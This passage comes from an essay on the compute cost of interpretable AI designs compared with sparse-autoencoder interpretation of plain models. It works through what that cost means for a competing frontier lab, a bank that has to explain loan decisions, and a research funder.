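and the break-even k is 1 + f − f_d. A design gets credit only for the analysis it saves. If it needs as much as the plain model does, the break-even k is 1 and charging the plain model achieves nothing. With a k of 1.18 and both shares at 0.15, the adjusted penalty is 1.16, compared with 1.03 when the design's own analysis is left out.

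### A frontier laboratory in competition

The plain model is the right baseline for predicting whether a leading laboratory will adopt an interpretable design. The laboratory's competitors can choose to spend no compute on interpretation (f = 0), and customers compare capabilities and prices.

The penalty can be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 suggests a rate. If a laboratory's training compute also grows fourfold each year, a design with penalty k reaches a given capability later than a plain model by

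log k / log 4 years

A k of 1.18 means a delay of about six weeks, a k of 2 means six months, and a k of 100 means more than three years. Compute for an SAE suite at f = 0.15 would add about five weeks, but the laboratory can train the suite after releasing the model, without delaying it. A laboratory might accept a six-week delay for a model it can inspect, especially if the model also sells better to cautious customers, but it would not accept a delay of three years.

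The interpreted model is still the right baseline for one decision inside the laboratory. If the laboratory has already set aside compute for SAEs and would need less of it with an interpretable design, the saving is real. The laboratory should then use its own planned f, not a figure from a public suite built for other purposes.

Coordination would also make the interpreted baseline relevant to the outside comparison, which a single company's good intentions don't do. If every leading developer agreed to interpret its models, as in the coordination Christiano describes, each would have a compute overhead of at least the smaller of f and k − 1, but none would fall behind by doing so. Such an agreement is at least conceivable, with perhaps 5 to 15 companies at the frontier.

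None of this helps weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues think are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense models. They suggest narrow bridged models instead, which would let the laboratory keep its plain model and spend compute only on the questions it chose. The results could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

### A lender that has to give reasons

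Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and has to tell rejected applicants why. It can't use a plain model without explanations, so the interpreted model is the right baseline. But the bank probably didn't train either model, so the training penalty affects it only through the price. It has to compare the compute each model uses to make and explain decisions.

That amount is small. Assessing a million applications of 1,000 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 11 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. One way to explain a decision is to hide each part of the application in turn and see how the answer changes. If every application has 200 parts, this takes 200 more passes per application, or about 2,250 hours for the million applications. At $3 an hour, the explanations would cost less than $7,000. Steerling-8B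 also measures the influence of input words by replacing them, so it would need a similar number of passes.

The quality of the explanations matters far more to the bank than the compute does. Steerling-8B has an advantage because its training prepared it for missing words and its concept contributions are exact. But it can't show why a concept was active, which an applicant might reasonably want to know. A circuit that explains most of a behaviour might be acceptable for research, but it could leave out the factor that decided a particular case.

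The bank should also consider a third option, a scorecard that a loan officer can read, which needs neither an SAE suite nor a concept module. Much of a loan application is tabular data, where, as Rudin argued, simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones. The comparison between the two language-model routes is relevant only if the bank needs a language model, perhaps to read letters or business plans.

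### A research funder choosing between the two

A funder wants to know which line of work will improve understood models or reduce the compute they need. It should count all the compute that both routes need, which again makes the interpreted model the right baseline. The current values of k and f matter less to the funder than how far a grant could lower them.

The tax is the smaller of k − 1 and f, so improving an interpretable design lowers the tax only if k − 1 ends up below f. Reducing the penalty for weight-sparse transformers from 100 to 10 would be a great technical success, but a developer who could get the same understanding from a suite at f = 0.15 would still use the suite. Reducing k from 1.2 to 1.1 for a concept module would change that developer's choice. A funder considering only deployment should therefore prefer designs whose penalty is already small.

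Weight-sparse models may still be worth funding as scientific instruments, because they show complete mechanisms that SAEs don't. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models contain the same basic circuits, so that researchers could learn from sparse models what to look for in frontier ones. They have some early evidence that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. This shows that the models make similar mistakes, but not that they work in the same way.

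For an instrument, the absolute amount of compute matters more than the ratio. A sparse model with GPT-3's capability would take roughly 500 times as much compute as the entire first Gemma Scope suite, and possibly 5,000 times as much. A funder could support many smaller projects for the same money, and according to the notes on his essay, Amodei thinks researchers can do much interpretability work without vast compute budgets.

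The arguments for interpretable designs are also not yet settled. hisku thinks the designs' capability penalty may be more manageable than it first appears, and says the question for alignment is whether the penalty is worth accepting, not whether it is zero. hisku also warns that confident claims in this area outpace the evidence. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), which advises public-interest institutions on supporting alignment work, recommends thinking systematically about whether such efforts are effective and likely to be beneficial. One possible side effect is that faster software for sparse networks would also help developers who have no interest in interpretability.

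Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often claim gains in interpretability without testing their method against simpler alternatives. Funders could make such a test a condition of a grant. For a new interpretable design, the alternative should be a plain model together with the best post-hoc interpretation that the same total compute can provide.
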